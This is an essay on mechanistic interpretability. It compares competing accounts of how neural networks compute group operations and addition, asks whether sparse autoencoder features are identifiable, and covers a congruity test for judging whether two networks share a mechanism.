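Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. Draw an equilateral triangle with sides of length 4 and measure along its base from the middle. The corners lie at 2, 0 and −2, which are the numbers in the coset neuron. On this account, each neuron follows the shadow that a corner casts on a line as the shuffles move the triangle around. It gives the same value to all the shuffles that put that corner in the same place, as Stander and colleagues had observed, and the movements are the ones that Chughtai and colleagues' matrices describe. Wu and colleagues prove that the weights a neuron applies to one of its inputs have both of the earlier properties exactly when they take this form. They add that all the neurons in a circuit must use the same line, or their outputs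 won't combine correctly. (With five cards, the triangle becomes five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.)

They also proposed a demanding test of whether someone understands how a network works, which is to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. The proof starts from an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It compares the right answer's lead over the other answers in that network with how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the lead is bigger, the real network must be right. If the corner account holds, all the inputs to the idealised network are alike in the relevant way, so a single run is enough to check that network's accuracy.

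Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on five-card shuffles. The proofs based on cosets alone guaranteed 0 per cent accuracy. The proofs based on corners and shadows guaranteed 50.4 per cent on average, and took about a third of the time needed to try every pair. Their guarantee was close to 100 per cent for about half of the networks and 0 for the rest. Many of the networks with a guarantee of 0 don't fit the account, for example because they use different lines within one circuit. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent.

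These results show that the coset account was incomplete, but they don't show that it was false. Wu and colleagues admit that turning an informal explanation into a proof takes judgement, so a poor guarantee from the proof is only weak evidence against the explanation. They criticize the earlier interventions more strongly, because repeating them on a network that the coset account could not fit gave results in the same direction as before.

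I would class this dispute as underdetermination, made worse by overconfidence. Each team had found a real property of the neurons and mistaken it for the whole algorithm, and a closer look at the same weights showed how the properties fit together. Chughtai and colleagues had also found that networks with different random starting weights learn different representations, and that they learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The new account explains this difference, because Wu and colleagues calculate that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the more common representation and 100 for the other. However, the networks that don't fit the new account still have both of the older properties, and how they combine their neurons is only partly understood.

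Later theory supports the representation half of the synthesis more than the coset half. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, study a simplified network that squares each neuron's total. They prove that training almost surely makes each neuron use a single basic representation and follow one arrow's shadow on one line. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, call the same property in their own construction essentially equivalent to Wu and colleagues' main claim. But the arrow in these results can point anywhere. With three cards, an arrow that doesn't lie along one of the triangle's lines of symmetry lands in six different places under the six shuffles, so the neuron doesn't sort the shuffles into cosets.

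A similar dispute, over the Clock and Pizza methods of modular addition, may rest on a mistake. On a twelve-hour dial, a Clock network should reach the same internal state for 8 + 6 as for 7 + 7, because the angles have the same sum. A Pizza network adds the clock hands as arrows, so two hands at 7 make a longer arrow than hands at 8 and 6. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded one network of each supposed type from the original researchers and found the Pizza pattern in both. They conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in networks like these. If they are right, the two networks used the same algorithm all along, and a better choice of measurement would have shown this at the start.

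### One sum under three accounts

Accounts of how language models add seem to conflict more sharply. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models and found that a small share of the neurons in the middle and late layers performs most of the computation. In Llama 3 8B, 91 per cent of these neurons responded to simple patterns, such as an even first number or an answer in a certain range. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and together these increases usually give the right answer the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and deny that the models follow a single algorithm.

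In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose that a model stores a number as positions on four dials, which have 2, 5, 10 and 100 places, and a position on a straight line. A dial and a line together make a helix. To add two numbers, the model turns the dials for one by the amounts shown on the dials for the other. Lindsey and colleagues give a third account, which describes two parallel pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

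| Account | How the model gets 36 + 59 |
|---|---|
| Heuristics | One neuron favours answers from 90 to 100 and another favours answers that end in 5. Only 95 gets both |
| Dials | The dials read 0, 1, 6 and 36 for the first number, and 1, 4, 9 and 59 for the second. For the sum they read 1, 0, 5 and 95 |
| Parallel pathways | One pathway puts the answer near 92, and the other works out that it ends in 5 |

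The neurons in the top row are invented, but they show how much the accounts have in common. The dial with ten places gives the last digit. The straight line and the dial with 100 places give the approximate size, because neighbouring places on that dial are 3.6 degrees apart and easy to confuse. A neuron that responds when the sum's ten-place dial reads 5 is itself a heuristic for answers that end in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the most important neurons in GPT-J, an older language model, as responding to the dial readings, and the modelled neurons performed about 75 per cent as well as the real ones.

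The causal evidence for the two published accounts is also compatible, because one experiment tested which neurons matter and the other tested the form of the information available to them. Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons for one heuristic at a time, and accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's activations for one of the numbers with the values that the dials and line predict. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial formula with the same number of terms.

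Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models can't explain their remaining disagreement, which is about whether there is an intermediate step. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that GPT-J builds a representation of the sum in layers 14 to 18 and reads the answer off it in layers 19 to 27. On the heuristics account, the neurons contribute independently and in no particular order. In GPT-J, the earlier neurons respond mainly to the two separate numbers and the later ones to their sum, which favours an intermediate step. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find the operation that produces the representation of the sum, and they allow that GPT-J may use other methods as well.

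Setting the dials for the sum to 96 after layer 18 could help resolve this disagreement. If the later neurons work only from those dials, they should all switch to 96, whereas neurons that work from 36 and 59 would still favour 95. Because further evidence could help decide the matter, the disagreement looks like underdetermination. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) also treats the algorithmic and heuristic findings as parts of a single explanation, and tries to connect them layer by layer in Llama 3 8B.

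More recent work suggests that at least one model has a general method. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the main finding of *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht and colleagues, 2026): Llama 3.1 8B uses the same decimal machinery for ordinary sums and for sums with months, weekdays and hours. The machinery has dials with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 places, and it doesn't need a twelve-place dial for months. To find the month seven months after August, for example, the model would add 8 and 7 to get 15 and then convert 15 to March. We would not expect rules memorised separately for each kind of problem to share machinery in this way. But the machinery consists of several interacting parts, so people who call it one algorithm and people who call it many mechanisms may be describing the same thing at different levels of detail.

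### Features that come back

These teams could all at least look at the same neurons, but researchers who use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may not even start with the same features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) acknowledge in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights learn different features. Features also tend to split as SAEs get larger. We would expect these results if there were no fact about which features a model has, but also if each SAE recovered part of a single true list.

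Peng and colleagues argue for the single list. Suppose a model represents a tree as (1, 0), a sidewalk as (0, 1) and a tree beside a sidewalk as (1, 1). An SAE could save space by learning one feature for the pair. But if a tree then appears alone, the SAE has to write it as the pair plus a feature for "no sidewalk":

(1, 0) = (1, 1) + (0, −1)

It now needs two active features where the natural list needs one. Their first theorem generalises this. If every activation is a sum of at most K features from a list of M, the features point in sufficiently different directions, and every combination of K features occurs in enough different proportions, then no other list can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K features active at a time. Under the same conditions, any shorter list will sometimes need at least 2K.

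If its assumptions hold, the theorem removes much of the non-identifiability, but as Peng and colleagues say, it doesn't show that they hold. The condition about combinations is the doubtful one, because trees and sidewalks might always appear together, like the wolves and the snow. The theorem also doesn't cover labels, so it can't help decide between "bridge" and "undetached bridge parts".

A second theorem implies that an SAE with too few features should still recover the most common ones on the true list, and that larger SAEs should keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this prediction on two embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features.

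| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Features of an SAE with about 4,000, sought in all five larger sizes | About 70 per cent had a match in every one |
| Features of SAEs trained on different collections of text | 26 to 59 per cent matched, depending on the pair |
| The same comparison with principal component analysis, an older method | Mostly 0 per cent, and never above 15 |

They also looked at three hierarchies: word prefixes, places and species. Some broad features disappeared in medium-sized SAEs, as the usual account of splitting predicts, but came back in the largest ones. This is the most impressive result, because somebody who thought features simply get narrower as SAEs grow would not have expected it.

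So a large share of features are not accidents of one training run. But about 30 per cent of the smaller SAE's features did not persist, and for some pairs of text collections nearly three quarters didn't match. Some of these may be errors, blends that a better SAE would separate. Others may combine features that always occur together in the data, in which case there may be no fact about whether the model has one feature or two. The comparisons across sizes and texts don't measure how many features survive a change of random starting weights alone.

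Researchers can also reduce the variation that comes from their own choices. They usually decide by trial and error how many features an SAE may use at once. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, instead let the length of each activation vector determine the number. They could do this because, when features point in nearly perpendicular directions, the squares of their strengths add up to roughly the square of that length. Their SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as the best hand-tuned ones. The method removes one setting on which analyses could differ, but it doesn't show that the resulting features are the right ones.

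### Comparing interpretations without stating them

Showing that two networks work in the same way may be easier than describing how they work. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test uses a sample of these networks because nobody can list them all.

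Take two networks, A and B. For each one, researchers find the circuit for some task and make variants of the network by altering parts outside the circuit, which shouldn't affect how it does the task. They then ask whether one variant of A is closer to another variant of A than to a variant of B, where closeness means how well a linear map turns one network's activations into the other's. The comparison scores 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. They do the same starting from B, repeat the whole procedure n times, and add up the scores to get s:

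congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If A and B work differently, each network's variants should always be closer to one another than to the other network's variants. With 20 rounds, s is then 40 and congruity is 0. If A and B work the same way, a variant of A should be closer to a variant of B than to another variant of A about half the time, so s is about 20 and congruity is close to 1.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose methods they knew. They designed six methods for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 networks for each method, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Congruity was high between networks that used the same method. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and only 0.01 between sorting and counting methods.

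They then applied the test to the task of completing sentences like the one about Alice, Bob and the menu. Earlier researchers had found that Pythia models of various sizes share one circuit for this task and that two GPT-2 models share another. The test results matched these findings, with average congruity of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this result is reliable, researchers could learn how the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights does the task by studying the one with 160 million.

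The test avoids arguments about labels, but its result depends on other choices. It requires a circuit, and different searches can return different circuits. It also measures closeness with linear maps, so it might classify two networks as different when they encode the same information in different ways. It can't show that an interpretation is correct, since two networks could share an algorithm that everyone has misdescribed.

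The middling score for the sorting methods raises the question of whether sorting upwards and sorting downwards are one algorithm or two. Sun and Toneva define equivalence relative to a chosen level of detail, because they found that defining "algorithm" without one gives absurd results. Once people agree on a level, they can apply the test to networks that have no good description yet. For example, they could compare the shuffle networks that Wu and colleagues' account fits with those it doesn't, to find out whether the ones it doesn't fit need a new explanation or only a looser version of the old one.
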